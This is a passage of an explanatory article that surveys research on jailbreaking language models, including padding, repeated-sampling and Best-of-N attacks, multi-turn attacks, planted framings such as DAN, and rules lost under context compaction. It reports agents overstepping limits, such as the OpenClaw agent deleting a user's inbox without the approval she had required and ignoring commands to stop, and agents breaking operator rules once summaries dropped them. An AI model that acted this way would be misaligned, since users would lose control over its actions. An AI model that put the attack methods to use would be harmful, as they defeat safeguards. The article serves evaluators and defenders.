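If the library's software combines a long document with a reader's question, it can put the question last. This should help with bare requests on models like these, but a reader who writes the whole message can still put the question anywhere.

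### Newer models

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They mainly studied harmful requests that a model has to piece together from fragments, but they included a control that works as a padding test. For this control, they inserted each of 100 AdvBench requests, word for word, at a random place in the text of unrelated books. At the end of the prompt, they asked the model, in neutral terms, to describe the procedure in the inserted material. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

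| Model | Harmful replies, no padding | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 28% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 models | 0% | 4% | 5% |

Unrelated text had little or no effect on most of these models. Gemini 3 Flash produced more than half of the harmful replies at 64,000 tokens, and without it the average would be below 3%. Its rate of harmful replies to the same requests rose from zero without padding to 45% with it, which is too large an increase to be noise. Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer and generation, was barely affected, so a model's developer and generation are a poor guide to how it will respond to padding.

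The low average is consistent with the large effect on Llama 3.1 8B because Fu and colleagues used unrelated text and random positions, both of which the earlier experiments had found less effective than relevant text after the request. Some of the safe replies may also reflect a loss of ability, since a model that fails to find a harmful request is scored as safe. When the researchers hid harmless tasks in the same way, GPT-OSS 20B recovered 95% of them without padding but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. The test also provides little evidence about prompts of several hundred thousand tokens, since 64,000 tokens is only about 6% of GPT-6 Astra's context window.

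A model's own reasoning also lengthens the text it reads before it answers. Fu and colleagues cite *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) among the evidence that reasoning can weaken refusals, but their own results show that it can also strengthen them. In the tests with fragments at 64,000 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B gave safe replies to 12% of requests with low reasoning effort and 63% with high effort. The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length, as it does with prompts.

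### Padding and agents

Agents build up long contexts in ordinary use because every tool result is added to the text the model reads. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a test set in which agents use simulated tools for harmful or harmless purposes. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which include step-by-step instructions, so that any failure would be more likely to come from the padding than from the task. They recorded how often each model refused and how much of each task it completed. In the main test, the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

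The four models behaved differently. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% with 200,000 tokens, while its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens, but the main text says the rate halved, which would make it about 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with moderate padding and completed more of the harmful tasks, then refused more often as the prompt neared the limit of its context window.

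Grok's figures are poor evidence that padding had made it dangerous, because by 200,000 tokens its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero and it could no longer carry out harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano's rising refusals are equally poor evidence that it had become safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and confusion may well lead a model to refuse. With 800,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000, but its performance was still getting worse. Some models also refused only after they had begun a task, when an agent may already have taken harmful steps.

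The position of the task had the opposite effect on success from the one in the chat experiments. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast lost their ability to complete harmful tasks faster when the task came before the padding than when it came after. This is probably because an agent has to refer back to its instructions at every step, while a chat model only has to start one answer. GPT-4.1-nano also completed more of the harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction than when it was relevant encyclopedia articles, and it completed the fewest when the padding consisted of other tasks. If relevant padding weakened refusals here, the loss of ability hid the effect.

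The evidence on agents is limited. Hadeliya and colleagues tested four models, three of them through OpenRouter, and could not rule out that a provider's filters caused some of the refusals. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* mentions initial experiments in which OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply in the middle of a long series of steps. It gives no figures, and the actions in the earlier steps, rather than the length of the prompt, could explain the difference.

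### Long jailbreaks and long answers

Jailbreak prompts that people share online are longer than ordinary prompts, which might suggest that length helps. In Shen and colleagues' collection, the average length also grew over time and peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new model versions with stronger protections.

As the prompts got longer, they also used more techniques. Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts into families. Prompts in the "Basic" family, which includes the original DAN prompt, averaged 426 tokens. Those in the "Advanced" family averaged 934, because they combined several techniques, such as claims of special access and orders never to decline. Users had a reason to add another technique when an old prompt stopped working, and each addition made the prompt longer. To separate the effect of length from the effect of the added techniques,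 a researcher would have to pad a "Basic" prompt with neutral text to 934 tokens and compare it with an "Advanced" one. The collection can't provide this comparison, and its prompts target models that are now out of date.

Longer answers can also distort the results, because an AI judge may score them higher. In *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) turned conversations that gradually work towards a harmful request into single prompts. They ran 230 trials on GPT-4.1, with GPT-4.1 also serving as the judge, and found a correlation of 0.338 between reply length and score. They suggested that the judge may reward wordiness and called for scoring that accounts for length.

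A correlation of 0.338 means that reply length accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores, and this need not be bias. Refusals tend to be short and deserve low scores, and complete answers usually need more words than partial ones, so a fair judge would also produce a positive correlation. The study's other results also suggest that reply length does not determine the score. Two of its five prompt formats had the same success rate, 52%, although replies to one averaged about 6,600 characters and replies to the other about 1,400.

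If judges favour long replies, padding experiments would overstate the loss of safety only if padding also lengthens the replies. A researcher could measure the bias directly by adding harmless, irrelevant sentences to a reply and having the judge rescore it.

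## Why can a refused request succeed when it is sent again?

The attacks described so far change the model's input. A user can also resend a refused request unchanged and may get a different reply, because the model samples each reply from a probability distribution.

In the earlier example, the library assistant has a 90% chance of refusing a question about an ending and a 10% chance of answering it. A reader who is refused can press a "regenerate" button to get a new reply to the same request, which is called resampling. The chance of an answer is still 10%, because the site removes the refusal from the history before the model writes the new reply.

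If a user types the question again instead of regenerating the reply, the refusal stays in the history and probably makes another refusal more likely. Let x be the conversation up to and including the question, r_1 the refusal and x′ the repeated question. A regenerated reply is sampled from P(r | x), while the reply to the repeated question is sampled from P(r | x, r_1, x′). A programmer using a stateless API can send x hundreds of times without any refusal affecting the next reply.

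### What an average hides

For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the earlier formula for five trials becomes

1 − (1 − p)^k

The library reader has a 41% chance of success after five attempts and an 88% chance after twenty. A model that complies once in 100 attempts will look safe in a test with one attempt per request, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of success. The user still has to recognise the right answer. A reader who regenerates twenty times may get answers that name two different murderers and have no way to tell which is correct.

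The 63% figure applies when every request has the same p. Suppose half the requests have a p of 2% and the other half can never succeed. The average p is still 1%, but only 87% of the vulnerable half would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, which is 43% of all requests.

| Attempts per request | Every request has p = 1% | Half have p = 2%, half have p = 0 | One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do |
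|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request would give the same result for all three models in the table. For a given average p, the success rate within k attempts is highest when all requests have the same p, because the formula's curve flattens as p grows. Putting an average p into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on that rate.

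Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a real case in which the average was misleading. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests against Google's Gemma 2 9B. With SAGE, a defence that has the model assess each request before answering it, 99.8% of the attempts failed, compared with 95.6% with a separate safety classifier. SAGE let through about 20 harmful replies and the classifier about 440, yet the attack succeeded at least once on 12 requests with SAGE and only 10 with the classifier. If the harmful replies were spread evenly over the requests, the formula would predict about 18 such requests with SAGE and 99 with the classifier.

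### How stable refusals are

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models respond differently to the same request. Larsen sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model replied to every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed determines the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the replies as refusals, partial answers or full answers. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label.

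The table gives the same share for the five replies at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

At temperature 0, all five replies should be identical, but rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The judge is also inconsistent. Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes on Qwen2.5 at temperature 0 to the judge alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of requests had differing labels across all 20 replies when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge, and 32% did when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge.

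These percentages overstate how often a refusal turns into a harmful answer, because they include changes from a refusal to a partial answer. Much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of those, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies had the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. Refusals seem least consistent where it is unclear what the model should refuse. Raising the temperature did not always produce more harmful answers. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because some replies had become incoherent.

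On Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends between one and ten samples per request, depending on the temperature. That may be enough to learn how a model usually behaves, but a user who resends a refused request is looking for an unusual reply. If a request succeeds in 1% of attempts, ten samples will include no successes about 90% of the time.

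Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B and sampled 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% under all three of their automated judges. With 100 replies, it was 100% under a search for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed a published scoring guide. When the researchers read the replies themselves, they found a rate of about 42%.

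The last figure is the most believable of the four, but it is an informal estimate based on subjective criteria. The phrase search counted incoherent text as a success, and nobody had checked Qwen3-30B's accuracy in this setting, although its verdicts mostly agreed with the manual reading. Sampling many replies also gives a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, it will flag at least one in 100 refusals about 63% of the time, and the request will count as a successful jailbreak even though the model never complied.

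If 42% is roughly right, very rare failures could explain it. If p were the same for every request, the model would need to comply only 0.54% of the time. A test with one attempt at each of the 50 requests would then average about 0.3 successes, so it would usually find none. Llama 2 is from 2023, but newer models can fail in the same way, as DeepSeek-R1 did when Struppek and colleagues repeated their requests without a prefill.

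### Changing the prompt as well

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, combined repeated attempts with small random changes to the prompt, such as altered capitalization and scrambled letters. Their program sends a new variant each time and stops at the first harmful reply. Both the prompt and the model's random sampling vary between attempts, whereas resending the same prompt varies only the sampling.

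The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests and up to 10,000 attempts at temperature 1. They checked apparent successes by hand and accepted incomplete answers if they contained relevant information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when asked once in the original wording. The success rate was 41% with 100 varied attempts and 78% with 10,000. On GPT-4o, it was 50% with 100 attempts and 89% with 10,000. Both models are now old. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) add OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to the systems the attack can break in the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

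With 500 attempts at each request, the varied prompts succeeded on 24% to 68% of requests on three models, 3.5 to 22 times as many as the unaltered prompts. Resending the unaltered prompts therefore succeeded on only about 2% to 20% of requests, well below Nguyen and colleagues' estimate for Llama 2 with 100 attempts. At temperature 0, extra attempts hardly raised the unaltered prompts' success rate, which makes sense because the replies were nearly identical.

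Other jailbreaks can raise the chance of success on each attempt. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt with 100 fabricated exchanges, used alone, succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combining it with the varied attempts reduced the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

A prompt that had worked once often failed the next time. The researchers resent each successful text prompt 100 times at temperature 1, and the share of harmful replies ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2024 paper gives inconsistent averages of about 20% in its introduction, 30% in its main text and 32% in a table caption. The six models in that table average 29%.

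Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and does not find reliable jailbreaks, but the wording seems to matter too. Suppose only one in 100 variants of a question to the library assistant can succeed, and it does so 30% of the time. The average success rate across all the variants is then 0.3%, but resending the variant that worked succeeds 30% of the time. Such differences between variants may partly explain repeat rates of 15% to 46%, although easy requests, for which most variants work, would also raise these rates.

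The results at temperature 0 are better evidence that the wording matters. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack's final success rate by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus. The largest drop was 27.7 points, on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Even with almost no randomness in the model's sampling, varying the wording was enough to find many jailbreaks. The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked.

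### Why success keeps growing

The success rate in the Best-of-N study followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts, N:

−log(success rate) = a N^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply that b is about 0.28, so the law predicts 57% at 500 attempts. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 0.39 and 69%. The paper reports 68% for Claude and 56% for GPT-4o at 500 attempts, so the two figures may be swapped. Across the text models, laws fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, but they tended to underestimate the highest rates.

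The law resembles the one for many-shot jailbreaking but has a different cause, since separate attempts don't affect each other the way fabricated exchanges accumulate in one prompt. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, the share that had not yet succeeded after N attempts would shrink exponentially, as (1 − p)^N. In practice it shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are harder.

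Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived the growth from this spread. They assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). For large N, they get

success rate ≈ 1 − c N^(−α)

where c depends on both parameters. A small α means that many requests have a p near zero, so the success rate grows slowly. When α is 1, the exact rate is N / (N + β). With β = 99, the average p is 1%, and the attack succeeds on 50% of requests after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000. With α = 0.5 and β = 49.5, the average p is still 1%, but the rates are 43% and 78%.

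An evaluator can use this result to predict the effect of more attempts than the budget allows. If n attempts have given a known success rate, the prediction for N attempts is

1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n / N)^α

For example, if 100 attempts per request succeed on 40% of requests and α is 0.5, 1,000 attempts should succeed on about 81%. If α is 0.2, they should succeed on only 62%. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the results of 1,000. They report a mean error of 1.66 percentage points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction. A simpler method had a mean error of 12.04 points.

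An attack that does better with one attempt can therefore do worse with many. On GPT-4.1 mini, prompts from an attack called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than Hughes and colleagues' random changes on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken them by the fifteenth. An estimate of α applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge used to measure it. In the Best-of-N study, requests that took many attempts on one model usually took many on others too, so some of the variation in the number of attempts comes from the requests themselves.

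Both growth laws predict that every request will eventually succeed. Under a Beta distribution, no request has a p of exactly zero. If the library assistant could never reveal half of its endings, the true rate would stop at 50%, but the fitted law would keep rising towards 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their attack might eventually succeed on any request, but say this needs testing at much larger N. A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 has some support, but a forecast to a million would depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where there are few data.

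### When 100 draws are really one

Within the number of attempts actually made, no assumption about the distribution is needed. Suppose a researcher stores M replies to a request and k of them are harmful. Putting k/M into the formula for repeated attempts gives estimates that are too low on average, because the curve flattens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead calculate the chance that N replies, chosen at random from the stored ones, include a harmful one:

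1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of 100 replies are harmful, the result is 19% for ten attempts and 75% for 50. The simpler calculation gives 18% and 64%. Averaging this result over all requests gives the success rate for any N up to M.

The calculation is exact for the stored replies, but it describes a user's chances only if those replies came from different attempts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that one of their own experiments had in effect repeated a single attempt 100 times for each request. The attack produced the same prompt every time, and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, so the replies differed only because of small variations in how the server processed them. Nothing looked wrong because each reply was real. The researchers changed the temperature to 1 and ran the whole set of experiments again.

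One recommended test of whether attempts were independent is to divide the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of draws. In the repaired experiments, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value should prompt a check but not an automatic rejection, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same message also produces identical replies. A high value doesn't prove independence, because the library assistant could word its refusal 100 different ways while applying the same rule every time.

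### Multi-turn attacks and extra attempts

Many jailbreaks spread a request over several messages, starting with harmless questions and gradually becoming more specific. These multi-turn attacks often have high success rates, but they also involve many retries. When the model refuses, the attacking program may reword its message, return to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. Returning to an earlier point removes the refusal from the history, just as regenerating does. These retries might explain much of the attacks' success.

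*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published attacks on 159 HarmBench requests with a large and a small budget. The large budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The small budget allowed ten exchanges, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

| Attack | GPT-4o, large budget | GPT-4o, small budget | GPT-5, large budget | GPT-5, small budget |
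|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |

On these two models and two Llama 3 models, the success rates of ActorBreaker, Chain of Attack and X-Teaming fell by 12 to 36 percentage points with the small budget. Those of Crescendo and Foot-in-the-Door changed by less than eight points. Foot-in-the-Door's stability means little because its own judge was lenient. When the researchers required three judges to agree, its success rates with the large budget fell from 71–93% to 12–25%. With the small budget and the same three-judge requirement, Crescendo had the highest success rate on three of the models, and X-Teaming had the highest on GPT-5.

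Another comparison suggests that elaborate planning may add little to repeated sampling. X-Teaming writes a different plan for each run, while Crescendo uses the same general strategy every time and its runs vary by chance. When both followed the same rules for retrying, Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs, and X-Teaming matched it after more runs.

The study does not show that extra attempts fully explain the results. The small budget could also cut a conversation short, and the researchers did not send the bare requests the same number of times as a control. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn conversations exposed more failures than single prompts when each had one attempt. But the single prompts were generated with a different method, so their quality may also have differed.

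Kumarappan and Mujoo's comparison is better evidence that the conversation itself has an effect, because the final request was the same with and without a history. On GPT-4o Mini, requests about illegal activities succeeded 33.5% of the time when sent once at the end of a conversation. Even if all these requests had the same chance p of succeeding on their own, a user would have to send each one about 58 times to match that rate. Extra attempts seem to account for much of the success of some multi-turn attacks, but on models like this one the conversation also makes a large difference.

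### What an evaluation should report

Evaluators should report the number of attempts with any success rate, and preferably a curve showing how the rate grows with more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites the request with DeepInception, which wraps it in fiction, on the open model Vicuna. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 64%, against 32% for DeepInception, when it could use up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one. When both could use up to five, DeepInception's rate was 66% and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal. Evaluators should also send the unaltered requests the same number of times, because otherwise they credit the attack with successes that plain resampling would have achieved.

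Temperature and other sampling settings determine how much the replies vary, so a test at temperature 0 can miss failures that ordinary users would encounter at a service's default setting. If users can change the temperature, the evaluation should cover the range available to them.

Researchers should also report what the judge counted as a success and how often the judge was wrong. In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data. The phrase search counted 144 of the 150 cases as successes, but Qwen3-30B counted only 4. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies selected for review merely translated the request back into English. The success rate also depends on how harmful a reply must be to count. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang, Liu and colleagues obtained some harmful content for 67 of 100 requests, but useful specifics for only 24.

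The most informative addition would be the number of successes for each request. Other researchers could use those counts to calculate the average success rate per attempt, the success rate for any smaller number of attempts, and how much the results vary between requests. Readers would also be less likely to mistake a rare failure for an impossible one. If the library assistant refuses the same question in 100 independent draws, its chance of answering could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that chance would refuse all 100 times about 5% of the time.

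## Does a planted framing last as the conversation grows?

A user who resends a request needs it to work only once, but in role-play jailbreaks such as DAN, the character was supposed to answer every later question too. A framing is a role, rule or premise that someone sets early in a conversation to govern later replies. In the library, a reader might propose that they and the assistant compile a guide to plots that discusses endings openly, then ask about one novel after another. The assistant may accept this premise in its first reply but drop it by the fiftieth.

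A planted framing can affect a reply only through the text the model receives for that reply. By the fiftieth exchange, the chat software may have deleted the framing or replaced it with a summary. Even if the framing is still there, it may influence the reply less than it did earlier.

### Cutting the oldest text

The simplest way to handle a full context window is to delete the oldest messages. If the window holds W tokens, the framing takes up f and each exchange adds e, the number of exchanges that fit alongside the framing is

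(W − f) / e

rounded down. Suppose f is 600, slightly more than the average jailbreak prompt in Shen and colleagues' collection, and e is 350. In a 4,096-token window, the framing and nine exchanges take up 3,750 tokens. The tenth exchange brings the total to 4,100, so the software deletes the framing. A million-token window has room for 2,855 exchanges. A reader who asked 20 questions a day would need nearly five months to fill it.

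An operator's instructions are even more vulnerable to this kind of deletion because they come before anything the reader types. Suppose the library opens each conversation with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and the reader's framing follows. The text exceeds the 4,096-token window in the eighth exchange, and the software deletes the instructions first. For two exchanges, the model's input then contains the framing without the instructions that might have contradicted it.

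The operator can avoid this by pinning the instructions, which means the software sends them in full with every request. It has to delete the framing instead.

| Exchange | What the model sees if the instructions are not pinned | What it sees if they are pinned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Instructions and framing | Instructions and framing |
| 8 and 9 | Framing only | Instructions only |
| 10 onwards | Neither | Instructions only |

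Safety training is in the model's weights, so cutting the conversation does not remove it. The assistant's trained reluctance to reveal endings would remain in every row of the table, but an instruction given only in the conversation, such as one to keep replies suitable for children, would be gone.

Software for agents often deletes text more selectively. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the last exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool results, and replaces older results with a short placeholder. It doesn't change the user's messages, so a framing in one of them would survive. But if the library's agent had looked up a lending rule in a policy file, the rule would disappear once that result was old enough.

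### Compaction

Many agents eventually compact the conversation, replacing the older part with a summary that the model usually writes itself. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits no longer reaches the model. According to Salle and colleagues, agent software usually compacts the conversation when the context window is 90% to 95% full.

In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. She described watching it "speedrun deleting" her inbox instead (Fortune, 2026). She explained that the arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents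 the keys to her emails*).

This explanation comes from Yue herself and may be incomplete. She had tried to delete all the instructions telling the agent to be proactive, but said she might have missed some. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Compaction of the earlier conversation does not explain that, since the commands were new.

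Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with GPT-OSS 120B. They asked the agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act without approval. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it. A scripted user message then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. The agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards.

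The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so the missing instruction explains many of the deletions but not all. In an example from the paper, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which could mislead an agent even if someone repeated the instruction.

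#### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues also inserted harmless user rules into long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and found that on average only 17% survived compaction. Keeping only the five most recent turns lost nearly every rule from the start of the history, as did LLMLingua-2, a program that deletes individual tokens it classifies as unnecessary. When GPT-5.4 mini summarised histories of 220,000 tokens, it kept between 6.7% and 98% of the rules, depending on the setting.

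Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real coding sessions. In 44 sessions with compaction, they identified 269 requirements that users had stated beforehand. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second AI judge. These requirements were written for the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues had added most of theirs to unrelated conversations, where they were less relevant to a summary. The models and software also differed.

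The losses also varied widely by kind of requirement. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it was asked to build from the files it has already written, but a rule such as "don't touch the catalogue" may appear only in the conversation.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary is based on the previous one. Salle and colleagues gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating and counted how many of the rules each summary left out. The average was 0.92 after the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

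If every compaction removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first one, about 2.9 of the three rules would be missing by the tenth. The actual loss was slower, probably because the models differ. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average, while Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. Any cheating in these runs had begun before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules cannot have started it. An agent that is already cheating may also be less likely to write the rule into its summary.

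#### What happens when a rule disappears

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how compaction affects rule-following. Chen gave agents based on seven models a rule, then ordinary work, then a request that the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while the full text was in view, but after compaction the models broke it in 30% of trials. Pinning the rule took about 47 tokens and returned the rate to zero.

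In a further test on one of the models, GLM-5.1, Chen changed only whether the summary included the rule. The agent broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back. The model also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so the missing rule explains the violations better than length does, at least for conversations of that size.

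Chen placed the same operator rules in four different parts of the input and found that a rule's protection depends on where the software stores it, not on whether it is a safety rule.

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System message that the software preserved | 0 points |
| User's standing instruction | 50 points |
| Entry in the agent's memory | 45 points |
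| Tool result | 33 points |

Safety training also gave some protection. Across all tasks, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as revealing personal data. A model can refuse these actions without reading any rule. For the library, an instruction to ask a librarian before cancelling a reservation is at much greater risk than a refusal the developer trained into the model.

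Chen used very short summaries, so the 30% figure may be too high for software that allows longer ones. When the summary limit rose from 15 to 300 words, violations fell from 28% to 7%. The main comparison also had only 27 trials per model. Wang and colleagues found the same effect with a different agent and task, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

These experiments tracked legitimate rules through compaction. A planted framing that reads like a rule would probably disappear about as often, but one that reads like the task might last longer, because summaries mostly preserve the task. For example, a summary of the library conversation could keep the framing that the reader and the assistant are compiling a guide to endings but omit the library's instruction to keep replies suitable for children.

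Chen saw a possible sign of this in DeepSeek-V4, which broke the rules in 59% of trials after compaction, compared with 37% when it had never received them. The summary may have made the forbidden request look like a normal part of the task. But the difference is only six trials out of 27, so it may be due to chance, and the overall rate across all seven models was lower after compaction than with no rule.

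### Text that stays but loses influence

A framing can also weaken while its full text is still in the input. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, using Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, which are now old. They had two copies of the same chat model talk to each other under different system messages. One might have to reply in French while the other had to sound very happy.

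After a conversation of eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the other speaker's message with a test question and generated a new answer. A short program then scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 followed its own system message less and less closely. It also gradually began to follow the other speaker's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from that speaker's messages.

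One possible reason involves attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. If α_{t,i} is the weight that one part of the model gives to token i at step t, the total weight on a system message of s tokens is

π(t) = α_{t,1} + α_{t,2} + … + α_{t,s}

If the model spread its attention evenly, π(t) would be s/t, so a 100-token message would get 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000. In the part of the smaller Llama 2 7B that Li and colleagues plotted, the share instead stayed almost level during each reply and dropped sharply between replies, so new text from the other speaker seemed to matter more than length alone.

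This only shows that attention and obedience declined together. Li and colleagues then tried to reverse the decline by replacing π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and reducing the weight on all other tokens to compensate. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The change made the larger Llama 2 follow its instructions more consistently but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. This is evidence that the loss of attention contributed to the drift, but extra attention might improve obedience even if something else caused the drift.

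Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) also found in *Constitutional Adapters* that a safety system message protected a small model less as padding separated the message from the request. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which agents increasingly broke prohibitions as the conversation went on but kept following instructions to do something. If that holds generally, an instruction not to discuss endings would weaken sooner than one to end each reply with a book recommendation. A planted framing often tells the model to act in a certain way, so it might outlast an operator's prohibition even when the software keeps both.

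#### Microsoft's cap on Bing conversations

Soon after Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. In the same post, quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*, the company added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. Li and colleagues later measured a similar effect, in which their model took on the other speaker's instruction.

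On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing conversations to five turns (a question and its reply) per session and 50 per day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023). Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model and that most users found their answers within five turns. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported that after five turns, users had to start a new topic with the context cleared. Five days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*.

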